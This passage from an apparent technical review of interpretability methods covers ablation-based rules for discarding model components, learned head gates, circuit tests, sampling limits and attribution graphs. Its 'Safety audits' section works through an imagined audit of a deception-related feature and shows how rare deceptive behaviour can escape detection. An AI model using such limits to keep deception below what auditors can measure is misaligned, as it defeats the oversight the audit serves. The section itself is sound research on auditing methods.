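2. Draw a random pair of prompts and a random subset of the remaining components. Each component enters the subset with a small probability, such as 1% or 3%.
3. Patch the whole subset at once and record the change in the metric. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
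4. For each component, take the mean effect of the subsets that contain it and subtract the mean effect of those that don't. Call the difference d.
5. Choose a threshold θ and test the hypothesis that the component's mean effect is at least θ in size, using t = (θ − |d|) / (standard error of d).
6. Find the lowest θ at which the test rejects this hypothesis for every remaining component at the chosen confidence level.

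Suppose a component has d = 0.02 with a standard error of 0.03. For θ = 0.10, t is 0.08/0.03 = 2.67, which gives a p-value of about 0.004 in a large sample. At 99% confidence, θ could be as low as 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.03 = 0.09. If the component with the least certain estimate requires a θ of 0.12, 0.12 is the bound for all of them.

This is an equivalence test in which the data determine the margin. It needs no correction for the number of components, because every component has to pass. If one component's effect were above θ, the overall conclusion could be wrong only if that component's test were also wrong.

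The bound applies to the absolute value of the mean effect over prompt pairs, so a component whose positive and negative effects cancel out would satisfy any such bound.

A small bound on a component's mean effect also allows large effects on rare prompts. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that a component with a real effect on a single prompt will get a low score, and they saw a few components in the IOI task that respond only to a particular name. Their version of the task uses six names, each the right answer on a sixth of the prompts. If a component acts only when one particular name is the answer, a bound of 0.05 on its mean effect allows an effect of 0.3 on those prompts.

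Rare effects also make the test less reliable, because it assumes that the measurements are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found that this was usually true, and suggest resampling the measurements (a bootstrap) as a more reliable alternative that takes more computation. But resampling can't add a kind of prompt that the original sample lacked.

Finally, the method assumes that the effects of patched components roughly add up. Suppose that either of two heads is enough for a behaviour, so patching one has no effect and patching both has an effect of 1. If each head enters a subset with 1% probability, only 1% of the subsets that contain the first head also contain the second. The expected d for each head is therefore 0.01, and the method could classify both as unimportant even though the behaviour requires at least one of them.

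### Learned gates

A researcher can train gates for all components together instead of measuring each component separately. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each attention head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. It adjusts the gates to lower the loss on a task and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

If a head has no effect on the loss, the loss doesn't determine the value of its gate. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point. An extra term in the loss pushes every gate towards 1 in one fit, which gives the values they call G⁺, and towards 0 in the other, which gives G⁻.

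| Role of the head | Gate when pushed towards 1 (G⁺) | Gate when pushed towards 0 (G⁻) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating: it helps with the task | High | High | G⁻ |
| Interfering: it makes performance worse | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

A head with G⁺ = 0.9 and G⁻ = 0.2, for example, has an irrelevance score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

In four Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, 63.0% of heads had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5 on syntax questions, compared with 64.6% on common-sense questions and 39.0% on mathematics questions. To check the scores, the researchers started from the G⁺ gates and ablated the most irrelevant heads one after another, and the log-probability of the right answer hardly changed.

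The classification was much less stable when the fits were repeated with different random seeds. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one of ten runs. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 72.8% of heads were facilitating on the syntax task in at least one run, but only 0.7% were facilitating in all ten.

Redundancy would produce this pattern, much as it makes ACDC's circuits differ between samples. If either of two heads is enough for the task, the seed may determine which head's gate closes. A single fit is therefore evidence that the model can do the task without a head as long as a particular set of other heads remains. It doesn't justify removing every head that was irrelevant in at least one run.

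Nam and colleagues account for this when they compare their scores with patching results, by taking each head's highest facilitation score over several runs. It is safer to discard a head only if it scores low in every run, although each extra run makes it more likely that an unimportant head will score high by chance.

Learned gates don't prevent dilution or cancellation either, because the researchers fit them to the total loss over a dataset.

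A variant of the method shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. Nam and colleagues trained gates to preserve a model's ability to infer a task from examples while removing its ability to follow a written instruction for the same task. They trained the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth, turning singular nouns into plurals. With the gates, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% on prompts with examples and from 98% to zero on prompts with instructions. A researcher who tested only prompts with examples would conclude that the suppressed heads hardly matter for forming plurals.

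### Testing a circuit and what it leaves out

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposes five tests of whole circuits. The first three are strict, and the last two compare the circuit with random ones.

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on about half the inputs |
| Independence | With the circuit knocked out, the rest of the model's score is unrelated to the full model's score |
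| Minimality | The circuit has no unnecessary connections |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit does more damage than at least 90% of random knockouts |

Of the six published circuits tested, two came from transformers compiled from short programs, and both passed all three strict tests. The circuit for induction, which continues a repeated sequence, passed the independence and minimality tests. A circuit that completes variable names in Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The circuits for IOI and for naming a later year passed none of the three.

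The independence test is the most directly relevant to discarded components because it covers all of them together. When the IOI circuit fails this test, the components outside the circuit must still carry information about the task. This is consistent with the finding that those components have a substantial joint effect, which changes sign when the circuit is missing.

Passing the equivalence test of Shi and colleagues is weaker evidence than failing it. Despite its name, the test reverses the statistical procedure described above. Its null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model are equivalent, so a circuit can pass because there is too little data to detect a difference. The independence test has the same weakness. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often either test misses a real difference.

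The equivalence test also does not measure the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 5 points above the model on half the inputs and 5 points below it on the other half would pass.

To test minimality, the researchers first estimated how much removing an unnecessary connection typically changes the score. They added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the new connections, and recorded the mean absolute change in score. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary unless removing it clearly changes the score more than 90% of these random removals do.

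In a follow-up experiment, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the IOI circuit and 50% of those in the year circuit with little loss of faithfulness. They could also remove a few connections from the circuit for variable names, even though it had passed the minimality test. In that small model, the random connections had effects close to zero, so a connection in the circuit could have a larger effect than they did and still contribute almost nothing.

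All four circuits from trained models passed the partial necessity test when the random knockouts came from outside the circuit. The components the researchers kept were therefore more important than random sets of discarded components, but the discarded components could still have sizeable effects. The amount of damage is also hard to interpret by itself. When the replacement values came from counterfactual prompts, knocking out the entire model did less damage on IOI and the year task than knocking out the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation.

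### What a sample can miss

All of these rules can fail if the dataset doesn't include the inputs on which a component matters. Suppose that a component matters only in a context found in 0.1% of inputs. The probability that 1,000 independent inputs contain no such context is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

In that case, all 1,000 measured effects are zero. The estimated mean and its standard error are also zero, so the component passes an equivalence test for any margin.

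The sample does still limit how common the context can be. If the context has frequency f, the probability of missing it in n independent inputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives, for large n,

f ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

So if a context doesn't occur in n inputs, its frequency is below about 3/n with 95% confidence:

| Independent inputs without an occurrence | Upper limit on frequency |
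|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003%, or 3 in a million |

A researcher who has measured no effect on any of 1,000 inputs can say that the component probably matters on fewer than 0.3% of inputs from the same source. If its effect on those inputs could be as large as 10, the mean effect could be as large as 0.03, even though the standard error computed from the sample is zero.

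If a context occurs in 0.1% of inputs, a random sample of about 3,000 inputs has a 95% chance of including it at least once. Such a sample contains only three occurrences on average, which is too few for a good estimate of the conditional effect. Collecting examples of the context on purpose takes much less work than enlarging the random sample, if the researcher knows what to look for.

The 3/n limit also applies only to the distribution the researcher sampled. Testing a head on a million IOI prompts generated from 15 templates can't show how it behaves on a sentence that none of the templates can produce.

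### Ablation on unfamiliar inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared an ablation's effects on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, while every invalid string had neither property. A model could therefore classify the training data perfectly by either counting brackets or checking the nesting.

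The unfamiliar strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were badly nested, as in "())(". A model that counts brackets accepts these strings, while one that checks nesting rejects them. The researchers defined accuracy on these strings as the share that a model rejects.

They then forced all the attention heads in each model to attend equally to every earlier token. On familiar strings, accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average. On unfamiliar strings, the effects were substantial. Accuracy fell in models with heads that consistently attend to nesting errors, but rose in models with heads that attend to errors only when the string's last position is itself an error. Across models, the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of only 0.24.

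Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. They didn't test this directly, and part of the result may have a simpler explanation. Every model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so an ablation could have made many answers less certain without changing them. Either way, the small loss on familiar strings was a poor predictor of what the attention patterns did on other strings. Li and colleagues conclude that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

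A negative result can also be correct. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained 79 models to turn English statements into questions. They found heads whose attention predicted which grammatical rule a model would apply to unfamiliar sentences, but ablating these heads left that behaviour essentially unchanged. Both experiments used small models trained on artificial data, so they don't show how common either outcome is in large language models.

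### Safety audits

An auditor may want to know whether a component contributes to a dangerous behaviour that the model shows only rarely. Consider an imagined audit in which a laboratory suppresses a learned feature related to deception and counts deceptive answers in 1,000 conversations, with and without the feature:

| Conversations | Deceptive answers, feature active | Deceptive answers, feature suppressed | 90% interval for the change |
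|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | No useful estimate |
| Ordinary, second sample | 2 | 4 | −0.2 to +0.6 percentage points |
| Designed to elicit deception | 400 | 390 | −4.6 to +2.6 percentage points |

(The intervals treat the two sets of conversations as independent and use a normal approximation, which is rough for counts as low as 2 and 4.)

In the first row, deception never occurred, so suppressing the feature could not have reduced it, and the laboratory can't conclude that the feature has no role in deception. The change in the second row isn't statistically significant, but the interval includes an increase of 0.6 percentage points, which would quadruple the rate of deception from 0.2% to 0.8%.

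If the laboratory had decided beforehand that a change of less than 5 points would be unimportant, it could use the third row to report that the feature's average effect on these conversations is within that margin. Other components may still compensate when this feature is missing, and the effect may be larger in a particular kind of conversation. The laboratory could test for compensation by suppressing related features together, and it could look for larger effects by reporting the change separately for each kind of conversation.

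Conversations designed to elicit deception may also differ from those in which a deployed model would deceive someone. In a simple example of such a difference, some of Li and colleagues' one-layer models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly but judged unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone. That rule would have misclassified half of the invalid familiar strings, so the models can't have relied on it for familiar strings. The researchers suspect that a mechanism left over from early training takes effect only on unfamiliar strings. If they are right, an auditor who ablated that mechanism and tested only familiar strings would find little or no effect.

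An auditor who never elicits the behaviour can still put an upper bound on how often it occurs in similar conversations. If none of 1,000 independent conversations contains deception, the rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A million similar conversations could therefore still contain up to about 3,000 cases.

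## Methods that report conditional effects

All the rules for discarding a component start from an average, so they can miss effects that averaging hides. Other methods keep more detail, from a few extra numbers per component to a separate causal diagram for every prompt.

### The distribution of effects

The cheapest of these methods needs no new experiment. A researcher who has measured Δ(x) on every input can report the standard deviation, several quantiles and the largest effects alongside the mean. Suppose that component P has an effect of 0.05 on half of 1,000 prompts and 0.15 on the other half, while component Q has an effect of 5 on 20 prompts and none on the remaining 980:

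| | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

P and Q have equal means, and the 95th percentile makes Q look less important than P because Q matters on only 2% of prompts. The standard deviation separates them, but a component with an effect of 0.8 on half the prompts and −0.6 on the rest would also have a standard deviation of 0.7. Low quantiles are therefore also needed to show harmful effects.

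The extremes are the least precise part of such a report. Only ten of 1,000 prompts lie above the 99th percentile, and the maximum comes from one prompt and tends to grow with the sample size. Researchers should compare components on the same prompts, and write new prompts similar to those with the largest effects to see whether the effects recur.

The distribution also doesn't show what the affected inputs have in common. In a comment on *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, its author suggests measuring how much of the variance a suspected factor explains. If a head's mean effect is 0.6 with one name order and 0 with the other, on equal numbers of prompts, the difference between the groups contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance. A standard deviation of 0.1 within each group adds 0.01, so name order explains 90% of the variance. The author also considers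 removing prompts until little variance remains, but doubts that anyone could do this without choosing the data to fit the result.

### Effects by subgroup

A researcher who already suspects that certain measurable properties of the input change a component's effect can use them as covariates and report the mean effect for each value. *A03 — Rubin Potential Outcomes / CATE* suggests the distance between tokens, the type of syntax and the length of the prompt as covariates. A large effect in one group and almost none elsewhere would suggest that the model uses the component only for inputs in that group. The estimates don't show why the effect varies or whether the researcher chose the right covariates. They also quickly become imprecise as covariates are added, because splitting 40 prompts by two yes-or-no covariates leaves only about ten per group.

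When covariates are continuous or numerous, the guide fits a causal forest, a method it credits to Wager and Athey (2018). A forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree splits the inputs at a covariate value, such as a distance of eight tokens, that separates large effects from small ones, and then splits the resulting groups again. To estimate the effect for a new input, the forest combines the effects in the groups where the trees place that input.

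A researcher who has measured Δ(x) on every prompt can instead fit an ordinary regression forest to predict it from the covariates. Either kind of forest can find only conditions that the covariates describe. If a head responds to repeated names and no covariate records repetition, the forest can at best find a condition correlated with repetition.

Searching for subgroups will also find some that don't exist. Suppose a component's effects have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to any of 20 independent yes-or-no covariates, each of which divides 200 prompts in half. With a separate test at the 5% level for each covariate, the probability of at least one false discovery is

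1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The standard error of the difference between two halves is 0.14, so the largest of the 20 differences will typically be about 0.3 by chance alone. A researcher who reported only the covariate with the largest difference would appear to have found a clear conditional effect.

The remedy is to hold out some prompts, search for groups in the rest, and test the chosen grouping once on the held-out prompts. In this example, the expected difference in the held-out set is zero, and the probability of a false positive returns to 5%. If the prompts come from templates, the researcher should hold out whole templates, because a random split would put near-copies of the same sentence in both sets. The same check applies when an algorithm groups examples by their attribution scores, as in the method of Rai and colleagues.

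### Causal importance at every token

Parameter decomposition makes the condition as narrow as a single token. It also looks for new components instead of starting with heads or neurons. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They wrote each of 24 weight matrices approximately as a sum of simple matrices, which they call subcomponents:

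W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

A subcomponent reads the activations along the direction v and writes along the direction u. A small correction matrix accounts for what the sum leaves out.

An auxiliary network takes the model's activations as input and assigns every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. The researchers then multiply each subcomponent by a mask m between g and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, one with g = 0.4 keeps at least 40% of its strength, and one with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the auxiliary network, but not the original model, to keep the values of g low while changing the model's output as little as possible under two kinds of mask. One kind is random, and the other comes from an adversarial search that uses gradients to find the masks that change the output most.

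A subcomponent's causal importance can differ between two uses of the same word. For example, one subcomponent in the third layer matters mainly on verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its causal importance is 1 on "do" and on the first "like", which is a verb, and 0 on the second "like", which isn't.

The decomposition used 9,972 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and on average about 205 had a causal importance above zero at a given token. Loss rose from 2.71 in the original model to 2.84 under random masks, and to 2.94 when the researchers removed every subcomponent with an importance of zero. The original model had reached a loss of 2.84 after about 27% of its training compute and 2.94 after about 12%, so the decomposition misses a substantial part of what the model learned.

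The adversarial masks show a more serious weakness:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

With enough searching, one can find combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose partial removal completely changes the output.

### Why the parts must be removable in any combination

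An easier test would remove all the unimportant subcomponents together and check the output once. Bushnaq and colleagues reject it because effects can cancel. If one subcomponent raises a logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the easier test would allow g = 0 for both. Removing only one changes the logit by 2, so both count as important under the stricter test.

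The easier test would also accept a decomposition that explains nothing. Someone could construct a lookup table in which each component reproduces the model's output on one training input and is marked as unimportant on all the others. Under the stricter test, the components made for other inputs may be partly or fully active, which would ruin the output.

A further reason is that explanations of single inputs should combine. Suppose a set S₁ of components reproduces the model's output on one input and a set S₂ does so on another. If the components outside each set can be removed in any combination, the union of S₁ and S₂ must reproduce the output on both inputs. A researcher could then combine explanations of single inputs to explain the model's behavior on a kind of text, and eventually the whole model.

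The stricter test doesn't reveal every dependence between components. Suppose either of two subcomponents is enough to produce the output. Giving one g = 1 and the other g = 0 passes the test, because no permitted mask removes the first. The penalty on high values of g favours this assignment, so the g values don't show that the second subcomponent could replace the first.

The researchers compared the two tests on the prompt "The princess lost", which the model continues with "her" with a probability of 0.586. They looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would predict "her", once with adversarial masks and once without:

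| | Search with adversarial masks | Search without them |
|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 150 | 6 |
| Probability of "her" with the rest removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Probability of "her" under random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Probability of "her" under adversarial masks | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two short paths. One carries information about the gender of "princess" to the next token, and the other detects the verb "lost" and promotes pronouns. They even predict "her" for "The lady lost". But the full model also has to suppress paths that would lead to other words, and the six subcomponents don't do this. A small circuit can therefore predict the right word more confidently than the full model and still omit most of what the model uses.

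The near-zero probability under adversarial masks is harder to interpret, because the six do well under random masks. An adversarial search over thousands of masks can find combinations that no researcher would try. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that complete robustness may be undesirable, since the search can exploit random interference from circuits that the model isn't really using. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough and suggest testing robustness to the ablations that someone is likely to perform. They have so far applied the method only to this small model and even simpler ones.

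### Attribution graphs for single prompts

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) diagram how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. They developed the method at Anthropic on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that reproduces the outputs of the model's MLPs from features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

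For a given prompt, they then construct an attribution graph:

1. Run the model and record which features are active at each token.
2. Replace the MLPs with these features, and add error terms that make up exactly for what the features fail to reproduce.
3. Hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their values from this run. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
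4. Calculate each contribution as the source's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection to the target on this prompt.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word, and from there to a feature that promotes "DAG".

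Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the last step matters a great deal. For another acronym, the researchers pruned the graph to different sizes and scored how much of the input to its important nodes each version accounted for:

| Nodes kept | Completeness (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Contributions in the graph are calculated in the substitute network with attention held fixed, so they aren't ablation effects. The researchers therefore treat a graph as a set of hypotheses and test them by changing features in the real model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first feature had on the second. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers. Error terms can also hide the mechanism entirely.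 When the researchers gave the model a malware request written in garbled capitals, almost every node on those tokens was an error term, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Holding the attention patterns fixed shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to a particular token. On some prompts, selecting that token is the most important step. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model picked out that word. Similarly, when the model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified the right option.

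Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this step. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the query position, which receives information, and the key position, which supplies it. If each stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum over i and j of aᵢ aⱼ (qᵢᵀ W kⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

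Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the directions of a feature at the query and key positions, aᵢ and aⱼ are their activations, and W is the head's matrix for comparing the two positions. The method lists the feature pairs that contribute most. It also calculates how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph, so a researcher knows which heads to examine.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names, and particularly to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in the attention computation of selected heads, roughly 3–10% of the model's total. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". When they froze the attention of the other heads, they could get the same result by intervening on fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. On the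 multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to tokens with features for a correct answer.

The new method explains attention scores, but the amount of attention a token receives also depends on the other tokens' scores. With only two tokens, one with a score of 3 receives 88% of the attention if the other scores 1, and 27% if the other scores 4. The method calculates scores for every position, but a researcher must still search by hand for the features that reduced attention to the alternatives. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues also replaced the transcoder with sparse autoencoders at every layer. As a result, contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the calculated values may be accurate only very close to the prompt under study.

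### Connections that hold across prompts

A transcoder also has connection weights that don't depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these weights hard to interpret, which makes it difficult to read the model's general algorithm directly from them. Because the model stores many features in overlapping directions, two unrelated features can have a large weight between them that never affects the model's output.

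They reduce this interference by weighting each connection by how the two features activate together over a dataset. A large weight between a French cooking feature and a computer code feature would contribute little if the two features were never active together. The weighted connection is therefore an average over the dataset, so it can understate a connection that matters only in rare text.

Weighting by co-activation also misses inhibition. If one feature always keeps another inactive, the two are never active together, so the weighting removes their connection along with the interference. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer. Graphs for single prompts can also miss inhibition because they show only active features by default. Ameisen and colleagues found this suppression by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan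 with one about the invented "Michael Batkin".

Restricting the domain works better. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 promotes answers that end in 5. The resulting description covers many prompts but is conditional on the task being addition.

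### Detail and generality

A description of what a model's components do on one input can be accurate because it doesn't have to fit any other input, but no one can read a separate description for every input. Combining these descriptions means deciding what to do with the parts that differ.

Bushnaq and colleagues found 160 subcomponents for a counterpart to the princess prompt, "The prince lost". Of the 150 for the princess, 95 also appear at the same position for the prince. Keeping every subcomponent from either prompt gives 215, and the total will grow as more prompts are added. Keeping only the 95 shared ones gives a shorter description, but it omits the subcomponents that carry the information that a princess is female, which the model needs to choose "her". Keeping those that are important on, say, at least half of a larger set of prompts would bring back dilution, because which subcomponents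 were kept would depend on how often women appear in the set.

Features that are too specific make the problem worse. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, although many features promote the word in particular contexts. A summary that kept only features shared across prompts would miss what the prompts have in common. The researchers therefore group related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

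Intermediate descriptions can keep the condition that matters. Haklay and colleagues use labelled spans to group token positions that have the same role, and witness-integrated effects summarise over several states of the other components. For the two royal prompts, a researcher could list the 95 shared subcomponents once and add separate lists for male and female subjects. This is shorter than a list for every prompt and preserves the difference between "her" and "his", but it works only if the researcher has found the right condition.

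### From tested inputs to new ones

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) follow Judea Pearl in separating three kinds of claim. Associational claims describe what occurs together, interventional claims describe what happens on average after a change, and counterfactual claims describe what would have happened in a particular case.

One example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations raises the refusal rate over a set of prompts, the change affects refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the change would work against a new kind of attack, or on any particular prompt in the set. Showing that the change would have produced a refusal on one prompt where the model complied establishes an effect on that run, but not on other prompts. More detail about tested inputs therefore doesn't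 by itself support a claim about untested ones.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for ablation, because a researcher can rerun the prompt with the component ablated, though they must specify whether other components may respond or must stay fixed. Claims about concepts are harder to verify, such as what the model would have answered if it had not represented a request as harmful. Testing that claim requires a change to the activations that alters only that concept, and perhaps nobody knows which change would do so.

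The authors also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They describe the study as a pilot. The figure depends on how they read verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use more loosely.

They recommend borrowing the theory of transportability, which sets out when a causal effect measured in one setting applies in another. Conditional effects are useful here because a researcher can reweight them. Suppose a head has a mean effect of 2.0 on code and 0.1 on prose. Its average effect is 0.29 on a test set with 10% code, and the prediction for a product where 60% of the text is code is

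0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.24

The prediction is right only if the head's effect on code is the same in both settings, and so is its effect on prose. If the test set contained only Python and the product's users write mostly Go, the figure of 2.0 may be wrong, and reweighting can't correct it. A researcher can check by measuring the effect on a sample of the new inputs. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit will work on.
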